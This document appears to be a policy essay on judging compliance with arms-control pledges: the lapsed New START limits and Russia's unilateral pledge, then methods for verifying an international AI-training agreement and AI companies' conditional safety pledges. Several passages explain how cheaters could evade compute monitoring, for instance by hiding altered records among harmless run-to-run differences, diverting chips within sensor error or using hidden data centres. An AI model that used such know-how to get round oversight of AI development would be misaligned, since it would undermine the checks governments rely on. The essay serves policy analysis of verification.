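One missile per visit is a small sample, but a country that was cheating could not know which missile the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and puts two extra warheads on each of 50, for an excess of 100. The probability that ten random counts a year would include at least one overloaded missile is 1 − (250/300)^10, or about 84%. If the country overloaded only ten missiles, for an excess of 20 warheads, the probability would fall to 29%. The true rates were somewhat lower because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. Inspections were still good at revealing large violations, though only mediocre at revealing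 small ones.

### Losing the inspections

The two governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic but continued to exchange data. In August 2022 Russia closed its sites to inspectors, using a treaty provision for temporary exemptions in exceptional cases. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) gives the official explanation that sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had disrupted Russian inspectors' flights, visas and payments, giving the United States an advantage. The United States replied that Russian inspectors could still travel. The joint commission might have settled this, but Russia postponed the November meeting.

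On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and failing to meet in the treaty's consultative commission. The department expressed concern about Russia's compliance with the warhead limit but did not find a violation. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550, while the United States reported 1,420. Without inspections, American analysts could not tell whether Russia had 1,549 warheads deployed or 1,560, so its refusal created doubt about its compliance with the limit even if it had not added any warheads.

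Three weeks later Putin suspended the treaty. According to Sputnik's *New START Treaty* (2026), he cited Western help for Ukrainian attacks on airfields that host Russian strategic bombers, and argued that arms reductions should also cover British and French weapons. The complaint about British and French weapons was as old as the treaty, but Western help for the attacks could give even a state with nothing to hide a reason to keep inspectors away from its bases.

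The United States responded in March 2023 by no longer sending Russia the twice-yearly data. In June it stopped most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and withheld telemetry from its missile tests. It offered to reverse these countermeasures if Russia returned to compliance. It also published its own totals for March 2023, but Russia did not reciprocate. The two countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

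The countermeasures were a proportionate response to Russia's refusal, but they also denied Russia information it would need two years later, when it made its own restraint depend on American force levels.

The State Department's assessment of Russian compliance in 2023 shows how uncertain such judgments become without inspectors. The department judged that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times, but it found no significant activity above the limits. Under a condition of "full compliance", an American president could have cited that possible excess as a reason to leave.

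### Putin's offer, clause by clause

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so in 2025 they had to negotiate something new, make political promises or let the limits lapse. Putin announced a promise to his Security Council on 22 September, and his spokesman said the next day that Putin had not arranged it with Washington beforehand (TASS's *Putin did not pre-notify Trump about New START extension*). The wording below comes from the Kremlin's *Meeting with permanent members of the Security Council* (2025).

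| Part of the offer | What it requires | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia will observe the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for a year after 5 February 2026 | Keeping to the numbers, without inspections or data exchange | Launchers mostly, warheads hardly |
| After that, Russia will decide again after "a careful assessment of the situation" | Nothing | No |
| The United States must act "in a similar spirit" | Presumably staying within the same numbers | Launchers mostly, warheads somewhat better |
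| It must also avoid steps that would upset the balance of deterrence | Whatever Russia thinks it requires | No |
| If it implements destabilising plans, Russia will "respond appropriately" | Nothing definite | No |

Lavrov's later version kept only the numerical condition, which still depends on what each side counts. Since 2018 Russia has claimed that the United States met the treaty's limits only by wrongly excluding 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52 bombers that it had converted. Sputnik reports that, by the Russian count, this put the United States 101 over. Lavrov has promised restraint as long as the United States stays within these limits, even though his own ministry's count showed that it had already exceeded them. Moscow has evidently decided to overlook this for now, but it could revive the complaint whenever it wanted a reason to abandon the pledge.

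The condition about deterrence leaves even more to Russia's judgment. New START did not limit missile defences. Four months before the offer, Trump had announced Golden Dome, a system that would include the space-based interceptors Putin objected to. Putin said that the "practical implementation" of these plans could undo Russia's efforts, which suggests that announcing them did not breach the condition. He did not say whether a prototype, a test in orbit or only a working system would.

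A month later Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said he also hoped Washington would show that it had permanently dropped the previous administration's "extremely hostile anti-Russian course" (Interfax (2025)). He did not quite make this a condition, but an American official working out how to keep Russia within the limits would now have had to consider warheads, satellites, Ukraine and the general tone of relations.

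A vague condition also lets a state keep its pledge when it might have abandoned it. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reports that in February 2026 DiNanno said the United States was prepared to expand its forces and field new theatre-range nuclear weapons if the president ordered it. On 3 March the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III, its land-based missile, with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, although each deployed Minuteman carries only one warhead (Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*). Russia could have called either event a step against the balance of deterrence, but it does not appear to have ended its moratorium over them.

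The one-year term is the most useful part of the wording because it gives Russia less reason to invent a violation. If Russia wants to stop in February 2027, it can let the pledge expire without accusing anyone.

### The replies

Trump first called the proposal a "good idea", according to Liang, but his government never formally answered it. In January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires" (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). On 5 February he rejected an extension, called New START badly negotiated and "grossly violated", and asked for a new and better treaty.

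Trump did not name the violation. The public record shows that Russia broke the treaty by refusing inspections, but on warheads it contains only the State Department's statement that Russia "may have" exceeded the limit. Still, the charge was a fair reason to hesitate. Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits without restoring inspections, so accepting would have meant relying on Russia's word about numbers it had stopped the United States from checking. Trump also wanted an agreement that included China, which Russia could not provide by limiting its own warheads.

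The day after Lavrov told the Duma that the moratorium held, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said the ministry had not changed its position of 4 February that neither side was bound any longer (TASS 2026). The two statements are compatible if Russia meant that it would hold back voluntarily but had no legal duty to do so. That is also the most likely reading under the law on unilateral declarations.

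Lavrov also said he had reason to believe that the United States was in no hurry to abandon the limits and would respect them for the foreseeable future. He was judging the United States compliant, and he gave no more evidence than governments usually give when they find a violation. Still, his statement was useful as a signal to Washington that Moscow was not about to abandon the limits first.

The two sides may also have reached a private understanding. Liang relays an Axios report that negotiators in Abu Dhabi discussed informally keeping to the limits for six months and resuming arms control talks. The Kremlin confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast from two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. Without published terms, neither outsiders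 nor future officials can tell whether anyone has broken such a deal.

If the six months began in February, they ended in August without visible progress. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026)). On 21 August Ryabkov said the Americans made no secret of being ready "at any moment" to exceed the limits and resume nuclear testing (Interfax's *РФ сохраняет открытость для поиска политико-дипломатических путей стабилизации*), but he did not claim they had done either.

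Putin said on 1 October that he was ready to return to talks. Nearly three weeks later, Ryabkov said there was still no bilateral dialogue beyond occasional meetings at international events (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

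Eight days before that summit, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization issued a declaration regretting that Putin's initiative "was not implemented" (Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)). Lavrov said Russia had been implementing its half since February. The allies probably meant that the United States never joined, but when a promise exists only in speeches, such a statement can make others wonder whether the promise is still in force.

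As of December 2026, neither government appears to have accused the other of exceeding the limits since the treaty expired. Russia has apparently not said what it will do when the year ends on 5 February 2027.

### What satellites miss

Without inspections, each side relies on national technical means and on whatever the other publishes.

| Subject | What remote collection can show | What it can hardly show |
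|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Silos, garrisons and many mobile launchers | How many warheads each missile carries |
| Submarines | The number of boats, and when they are in port | Warheads on their missiles, and whether a closed launch tube works again |
| Bombers | Aircraft at their bases | Whether a converted bomber can carry nuclear weapons again |
| Flight tests | How many re-entry vehicles a test missile releases | How many warheads deployed missiles of that type carry |
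| Storage sites | Convoys, guards and construction | How many warheads are inside |

New START's ban on hiding forces from satellites also expired, and Lavrov's promise to keep the numbers did not revive it.

A country can therefore exceed 1,550 without building new missiles, by moving warheads from storage onto missiles that have room for more. Specialists call this uploading. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States has 400 warheads on land-based missiles, about 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and about 1,930 in storage (Mail.ru's *США раскрыли данные о своем ядерном арсенале* (2026)). Some experts want to use that reserve. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) argues for roughly 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, about 700 more than the estimated total on missiles and at bomber bases.

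Crews could fully load the bombers with warheads in days, but this would not break the pledge, because the treaty counts each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it carries. Adding warheads to the submarines would take months, because each has to come into port. Adding them to the 400 land-based missiles would take years, by rough estimates, because crews have to open the silos one at a time.

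Russia could probably add warheads faster at first, as Gottemoeller warned the Senate. But it probably has fewer strategic warheads in reserve than the United States, so it might lead for the first year or two and then fall behind. In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that both deployed arsenals would roughly double if each side fully loaded its missiles and bombers.

If Russia still has 1,549 warheads on its missiles and bombers, adding one each to two missiles would bring the total to 1,551 and break the pledge, but no satellite would reveal it. Adding 500 would take convoys from storage and months of work at many bases. Analysts would probably see unusual activity, though they might struggle to distinguish it from maintenance or estimate the total. Satellites may therefore be good enough for Nitze's test of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond,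 but not for Lavrov's condition, which a single extra warhead would break. A promisor that relies on satellites should choose a threshold whose breach they can detect, such as an excess of several hundred warheads or visible work at a stated number of silos.

Russia also publishes much less than the United States does. An American upload would need orders, money and people, and would be hard to hide from Congress and the press for long. Moscow can therefore judge American compliance with the limits better than Washington can judge Russia's, which made the offer less attractive to the United States even though the limits were the same for both sides. RUSI's *Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts* advised American officials to work out why Putin was making the offer before accepting it, but also to consider the risks of rejecting it.

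### Does the restraint come from the pledge?

Even if both countries have stayed within the limits since February, this would be weak evidence that the pledge works, because they might well have done so without it. For example, the chance of ten months of restraint might be 95% if the pledge matters and 85% if it does not. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the pledge matters would then raise that estimate to about 53%.

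The 85% is a guess, but there are good reasons to make it high. Neither side had new missiles ready in large numbers. The United States now expects Sentinel, the replacement for the Minuteman, in 2033 instead of 2029. Russia is fighting an expensive war, and tests of its new heavy missile, Sarmat, have gone badly. The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 did not mention New START, and advocates of a larger force were still arguing for it after the treaty expired.

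The best objection is that uploading, or adding warheads to existing missiles, requires no new missiles. The United States could have begun with its submarines in the spring, and Russia could have uploaded quickly. Both therefore held back partly by choice, but fear that the other would upload could explain that choice without any pledge. Gottemoeller's argument to the Senate depended on Russia's capabilities and would have been much the same without Lavrov's statement. No American official seems to have cited Russia's promise as a reason to stay within the limits.

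The pledge probably helped in February. After the Foreign Ministry had declared that both sides were no longer bound, American planners might have prepared for the worst. Lavrov's statement gave them a reason to wait, and Russia gave up almost nothing by making it. Reagan's 1982 pledge had a similarly modest effect while the weapons it kept out of service were old submarines.

A harder test would come when one side has something ready to deploy, and the American submarines may provide that test. The 56 launchers in the old Russian complaint are four disabled tubes on each of 14 submarines. In 2025 Congress provided money to reopen tubes but barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026, weeks after New START was due to expire. In its last published totals, the United States had exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so reopening even one tube would break the third limit unless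 it retired another launcher or bomber. The work would probably appear in budget documents before it was visible by satellite. If Russia objected then, and returned to the limits once the tubes were closed again, its condition would look genuine. If it kept its moratorium despite a clear breach, the condition would look empty. If it began adding warheads to its missiles while the Americans were still at 800, the condition would look like a pretext.

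## Judging compliance with an AI agreement

Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its chips are training a new AI system or running an old one for customers, just as they can count missile silos but not the warheads inside. In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of AI commitments by China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He is too pessimistic about large data centres, but probably right about some of the other things an agreement might limit.

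### What a rival can see

An AI agreement could limit the computation used to train a system, the number of chips a country owns, what its systems can do, or what people use them for. Most proposals start with training and chips because these are the easiest to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) presents a cap on training as a stand-in. Ideally, governments might restrict AI systems until they had approved a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, but the science of AI safety is not yet good enough for that.

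Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and require approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover models of a size that companies were already training.

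The time a violator needs to cross the line depends on how many chips it has. The table uses the draft's estimates, with chip counts in units of the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power the chips draw | Could another country find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 70 megawatts | Easily, by satellite |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 7 megawatts | Probably |
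| 1,000 | 12 days | 700 kilowatts | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 70 kilowatts | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 11 kilowatts | Hardly |

The draft therefore exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would ever own more.

Better algorithms can undermine these figures, and satellites can't detect them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and inspectors would have to search for a server room instead of a data centre. The draft bans research on such algorithms, but a few people with ordinary computers could continue it, so a rival would have to watch the researchers. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 of them, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

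A change of use is even harder to observe. The same model on the same chips can switch from repairing a company's software to searching for ways to break into it. A government also cannot test a foreign system's capabilities unless someone gives it access. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons are likely to face severe political obstacles, because governments will not open these devices to a rival.

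*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into three groups by the cooperation they require: those that need little or none from the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the chips themselves. A promisor that relies only on the first group can therefore judge compliance with a limit on very large data centres, but can hardly do so for a limit on AI research or uses.

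### How the proposed checks would work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the country train its AI system as declared? Does the system pass the agreed tests? Do the declared activities account for all the work done in the known data centres? Does the country also have secret data centres?

Chip accounting mainly helps with the last question. It starts at the few factories that make the chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to its data centre. Countries would declare all clusters of more than 16 H100s within 120 days, update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken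 chips would stay on the list until inspectors certified their destruction. Inspectors could then subtract the declared and destroyed chips from those the factories had made, and look for the rest.

Compliance is hardest to judge for older chips. The draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the Chinese government declared every chip it could find, its count might be hundreds of thousands short, and American analysts could not easily tell whether it was hiding the missing chips or did not know about them.

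Inspectors who enter a suspected building can tell immediately whether it is a data centre, but finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do it. Taps on the network cables record the data that passes between the chips. The operator commits to its records in advance, for instance with a digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed them. A verifier then picks some of the records at random and checks them in a facility with no connection to the outside world. If the verifier reruns the recorded work and gets a different result, the operator would have to explain the discrepancy.

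If 1% of the records are false, a verifier that reruns 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance drops to 26%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is the output of 100 chips, which would need four months to reach the limit. The method therefore works best against large violations, which matter most. But two honest runs of the same program can differ slightly, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide changes among them.

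Power meters and other sensors provide a separate check on whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, but they would have to be very accurate. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips could be wrong by 5%, the operator could divert 5,000 chips without anyone noticing, and these would reach the limit in a little over two days. Inspectors can also make training harder. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished system does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but hardly train anything large.

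Chips could enforce limits themselves. Some already check at startup that nobody has altered their software. Future versions might log their work, block a banned training run or stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state. They think companies could refit existing chips in one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

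People can reveal violations that monitoring devices miss. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The MIRI draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and let American and Chinese officials interview researchers. Intelligence services add evidence from intercepted messages, agents and images, but their findings are the hardest for others to check.

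The next table compares the methods. The readiness column mostly follows Baker and colleagues and the MIRI draft, while the errors are partly estimates.

| Method | How ready it is | Main false alarm | Main missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Feasible for new chips, hard for old ones | Smuggled or poorly recorded chips | Chips hidden before the count began |
| Data-centre inspection | Familiar from nuclear and chemical treaties | A refusal that protects other secrets | Work at a site nobody suspects |
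| Rerunning declared work | Needs research and facilities both sides trust | Harmless differences between runs | Too few false records to appear in the sample |
| Network taps | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest kind needs new hardware | Unusual but permitted traffic | Training that needs little communication |
| Power and other sensors | Need research, manufacture and installation | Faulty or inefficient equipment | Work smaller than the measurement error |
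| Limits built into chips | Years away against a capable state | A fault that blocks permitted work | Old chips, or chips with secret flaws |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start soonest | A mistaken or planted witness | A small, loyal team |
| National intelligence | Already in use | A misread image or message | A small site in an ordinary building |

Baker and colleagues group such methods into six largely independent layers and think that each, once complete, could verify compliance alone. They also expect the device-based layers to remain easy to evade until research makes substantial progress. The layers may be less independent in the hardest case, that of hidden data centres. Taps and sensors provide no evidence about a site where nobody has installed them, so most of the evidence would come from chip records, informants and intelligence services. If a government had falsified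 its chip records before the count, several layers could fail together.

Governments have not said what they want to check. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, lists claims such as "this data centre runs only a model that has passed certain tests". It asks governments and AI companies which of these claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

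*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by a group from China, the United States and elsewhere, sorts verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It treats the three as complementary and notes that their maturity varies. Judging by the names, the first relies on people such as auditors and inspectors, the second on mathematical evidence, and the third on chips and data centres. The distinction matters for a self-judged condition because a government that receives an auditor's report has to trust the auditor, but it can check a proof for itself.

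Proofs could also ease the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, that inspections may reveal more than a state can safely show. Lawfare explains that with modern cryptography, one government can run an agreed program on its secret data, and the other can verify the result without seeing the data. The Oxford Martin School suggests running such tests in a data centre that both sides have checked. Such a proof would not cover a system that its owner never submitted.

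### Ambiguous signs

Suppose that power use at a declared data centre rises by a tenth and the declared work does not explain it. The MIRI draft sets out these steps:

1. The worried country notifies the other, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain within five days.
2. If the explanation fails, the worried country can take the matter to the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The Council may ask for documents or hold closed technical meetings.
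3. The Council can order a challenge inspection. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include military force.

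These steps are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. The draft allows five because digital technology moves so quickly, but in five days 10,000 H100s could do more than four times the computation it permits in a single run, and 100,000 could do 43 times the limit. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decisions.

Article VII of the draft may already contain the solution. It requires a country to switch off its chips when the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. If this applied from the first query, the talks could take longer without giving a cheat any advantage. False alarms would also cost far less. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s are worth about $310 million. If they last four years, leaving them idle for five days wastes about $1 million of their value, besides the lost business. The promisor could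 offer to pay this whenever its suspicions turned out to be wrong, which would discourage it from raising the alarm lightly.

Money would not persuade a government to switch off data centres that its intelligence agencies and armed forces use just because a rival questioned their electricity use. The draft allows special verification methods for such sites, and negotiators would have to agree on those methods in advance.

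### Who decides under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft has a technical body and a Council, but the United States and China would in effect still judge their own compliance, because the Council acts only when both agree and each can veto the technical body's decisions. China could block an inspection of a site in China, and the United States could block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft could adopt a similar rule by letting an inspection proceed unless both powers agreed to cancel it, much as snapback restored the sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them off.

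The United States and China would each judge for itself whether the other was complying. This is evidently intended, since Article X has each run its own verification effort. The agreement's best provision requires the technical body to pass everything it collects to both governments unfiltered. Washington and Beijing would then start from the same chip lists, sensor readings and inspection reports, and would differ only in their secret intelligence and their interpretation. Other countries have no vote in the Council, but the two powers can find them in violation.

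The two powers also judge each other before anything has gone wrong. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Under the draft, either may refuse without giving a reason. An inspector with orders to slow a competitor could reject run after run. Requiring inspectors to give reasons would at least make this visible.

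Article XII on Protective Actions gives the promisor its greatest power. A country with "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should normally follow sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting country decides for itself whether the evidence is credible. Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could justify an attack.

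The draft requires the acting country to publish a statement naming its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, but not to describe its evidence. The country may publish this statement after the attack. The Council then reviews the action, but the United States and China can each block an adverse finding about their own actions. The model clause for warheads requires more of a promisor that wants to suspend its own promise than the draft requires of a country that attacks.

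The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", but training an AI system is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Members of the agreement could arguably consent in advance to some measures against themselves, but countries that stayed out would not have consented to any.

The draft has no provision allowing a country to resume training because another has cheated. This makes sense if the danger is a machine that nobody can control, because a second project would add to the danger. But Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets an injured party suspend a treaty after a material breach unless the treaty provides otherwise, and a government could argue that the draft's silence leaves that right intact. The drafters should add a sentence stating whether the right applies.

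A country that wants to train again would otherwise have to withdraw. Article XV allows this with 12 months' notice, using the familiar formula about extraordinary events and supreme interests. During that year, the country must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards if it works on superintelligence. A similar text on the website If Anyone Builds It puts an international body in charge of supervising this, without the special role for the Council's members. Under either text, a country may decide for itself to leave but gains almost nothing by leaving. The authors concede that such barriers are difficult in practice and point to North Korea. It is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry to exercise a right to leave, so a government that had made up its mind would probably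 stop complying instead.

### When the limits should end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how governments should decide when the limits are no longer needed. None of the agreements he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, states the conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly deal with states that want to leave early.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping training compute, and he looks for conditions for raising the cap. A good condition should track the real danger, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have some precedent, in that order of importance. No condition meets all four criteria well. Anyone can verify that five years have passed, but the passage of time doesn't show whether raising the cap is safe. An absence of serious AI accidents is easy to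 observe, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments would be reluctant to let it make the final decision.

He recommends starting the limits at once and setting up a new organisation, which would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A fixed date, like Putin's one-year term for the warhead limits, gives a government that wants to leave less reason to invent a violation. Finke warns that companies expecting the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race.

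Finke also lets a party withdraw after extraordinary events, with only four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has just obtained enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. A member that gives notice on the day construction starts would be free to respond four months later, about when the data centre would open if it were built as fast as the quickest so far. About a quarter of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a notice period shorter than four months.

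Finke's four-month notice period protects the departing state from an outsider, whereas MIRI's 12-month period protects the remaining members from the departing state. Under a 12-month rule, the outsider Finke describes could train AI for up to eight months before the member could do the same. MIRI would instead have the members deny the outsider chips and, if necessary, destroy its data centre. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

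Both periods are too long when a member suspected of a violation already has its chips. In four months, 10,000 hidden H100s could do enough computation to reach the MIRI limit about a hundred times.

### Fast detection and sudden restarts

A party gains little by cheating if it can expect its rival to notice and resume training quickly. This is a reason to use sensors that report almost immediately and to keep data centres ready to train. But that readiness also lets any party abandon the agreement at short notice.

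To compare the two effects, consider an example in which the honest country needs a month to judge the evidence. The violator's lead is the time between its own return to banned training and the honest country's. If both countries have kept their chips, the honest country can restart in two weeks. If both have removed them, each needs 12 months to build a new gigawatt site. The last column applies the exit rule from the earlier section on proof, assuming that the loss from being cheated is proportional to the violator's lead and that ending a sound agreement would be as bad as falling 7.5 months behind.

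| Chips under the agreement | How the violator restarts | Detection delay | Violator's lead | Leave once the chance of a violation reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, under monitoring | In a declared data centre | 1 week | 1.75 months | 81% |
| Kept, under monitoring | In a hidden data centre | 6 months | 7.5 months | 50% |
| Removed | By building in the open | 1 month after work starts | 2 months | 79% |
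| Removed | In a hidden data centre | 6 months | 19 months | 28% |

Fast detection clearly helps. When the violator uses a declared data centre, the honest country loses so little by waiting that it can demand strong evidence before leaving, which makes it less likely to leave over a false alarm. Removing the chips helps only if nobody has hidden any. If someone has, the honest country falls more than a year and a half behind, so it should leave even when it thinks a violation is unlikely. An agreement that begins by dismantling data centres could therefore lead to more exits over false alarms than one that leaves them in place.

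Keeping the chips has a drawback when the judge is wrong or insincere. If a country leaves over a false alarm, both sides could be training again within weeks. If they had removed their chips, they would have had most of a year to discover the mistake. Keeping the chips also makes leaving easier for a government that simply wants to leave, since it doesn't have to build anything first.

A compromise would be to keep the chips but make them slow to return to training, for example by replacing the fast cables between them with slow ones. If putting the fast cables back took two months of visible work, a violator with a hidden site would have a lead of 9 months instead of 7.5, but everyone would get two months' warning of an open exit instead of two weeks. This seems a good trade for the promisor, who would lose a little protection against a secret cheat but gain more time to deal with a mistake.

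The same delay matters more to one country than to another. Finke puts American systems about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that still holds and both sides advance at their old speed once they restart, China would need a head start of more than seven months to catch up, so the United States could tolerate everything in the table except the hidden sites. If the United States cheated, China would fall further behind from the first day. China therefore has more reason to insist on fast detection, while the United States can wait longer for evidence.

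The weakest assumption is that every month of lead is worth the same. If AI systems begin to do most of AI research, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, and all the thresholds in the last column would be lower.

### Pressure that leaves the limits in place

Nuclear rivals can answer a violation by building more weapons. But if the danger from AI is that a system escapes everyone's control, a country that has complied makes itself no safer by starting its own project. It needs a way to hurt the violator while still complying. Wagman argues that a pact should set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and that it could then work without trust between the United States and China.

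Trade throttling means cutting a violator's supply of something it needs, such as chips, in steps that match the violation. The narrow chip supply chain makes such cuts possible. The MIRI draft would bar members from selling AI chips to outsiders but apply a presumption of approval to sales between members, so membership would bring a benefit that other members could take away.

A throttle works slowly, though. AI chips stay useful for a few years. If a quarter of a violator's chips wear out each year and it can't get new ones, it still has three quarters of them after a year. Losing chips at that rate would hardly interrupt a training run that takes weeks, but it would weaken a long build-up. The threat also encourages a country to make its own chips, which China is already doing.

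The United States already bars China from buying the most advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to cut off those sales. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how buyers use exported chips, narrower controls could replace the sweeping bans. Washington could then offer access to chips in return for compliance and withdraw it after a violation. But the promisor would also judge for itself when to throttle exports, and it may profit from doing so if the cuts hold back a commercial rival. The agreement should therefore fix the size of each cut in advance and restore trade automatically once the violation ends.

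Shutdown controls built into the chips would act much faster. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or licences that both would have to keep renewing. Finke calls an arrangement in which the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure a more favourable case, but does not rely on it. Without such an arrangement, he expects damage to a violator's reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply.

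The number of keys needed to stop the chips determines who judges compliance. If either country can stop the other's chips alone, a false finding or a hostile government could cripple an economy that depends on AI, and the other country would have the same reason to distrust the judge as in the repeated game. If both must agree, the accused will refuse. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which would work better if some were neither accuser nor accused. A single key would be less dangerous if the brake could only slow the chips for a few days at a time. None of these brakes would work on chips that inspectors had not found.

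## Conditional AI pledges made so far

AI companies have made promises that depend on what their rivals do, although they have no chip counts, inspectors or shared sensors to check what those rivals are doing. The promises are in safety policies that each company writes and can change itself. The most detailed are from two American companies, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

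### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic used to promise restraint almost regardless of what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. PC Gamer quotes an early version that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. However, Anthropic also warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

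On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The latest revision appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. In it Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

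Anthropic's main reason is the fear that if a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

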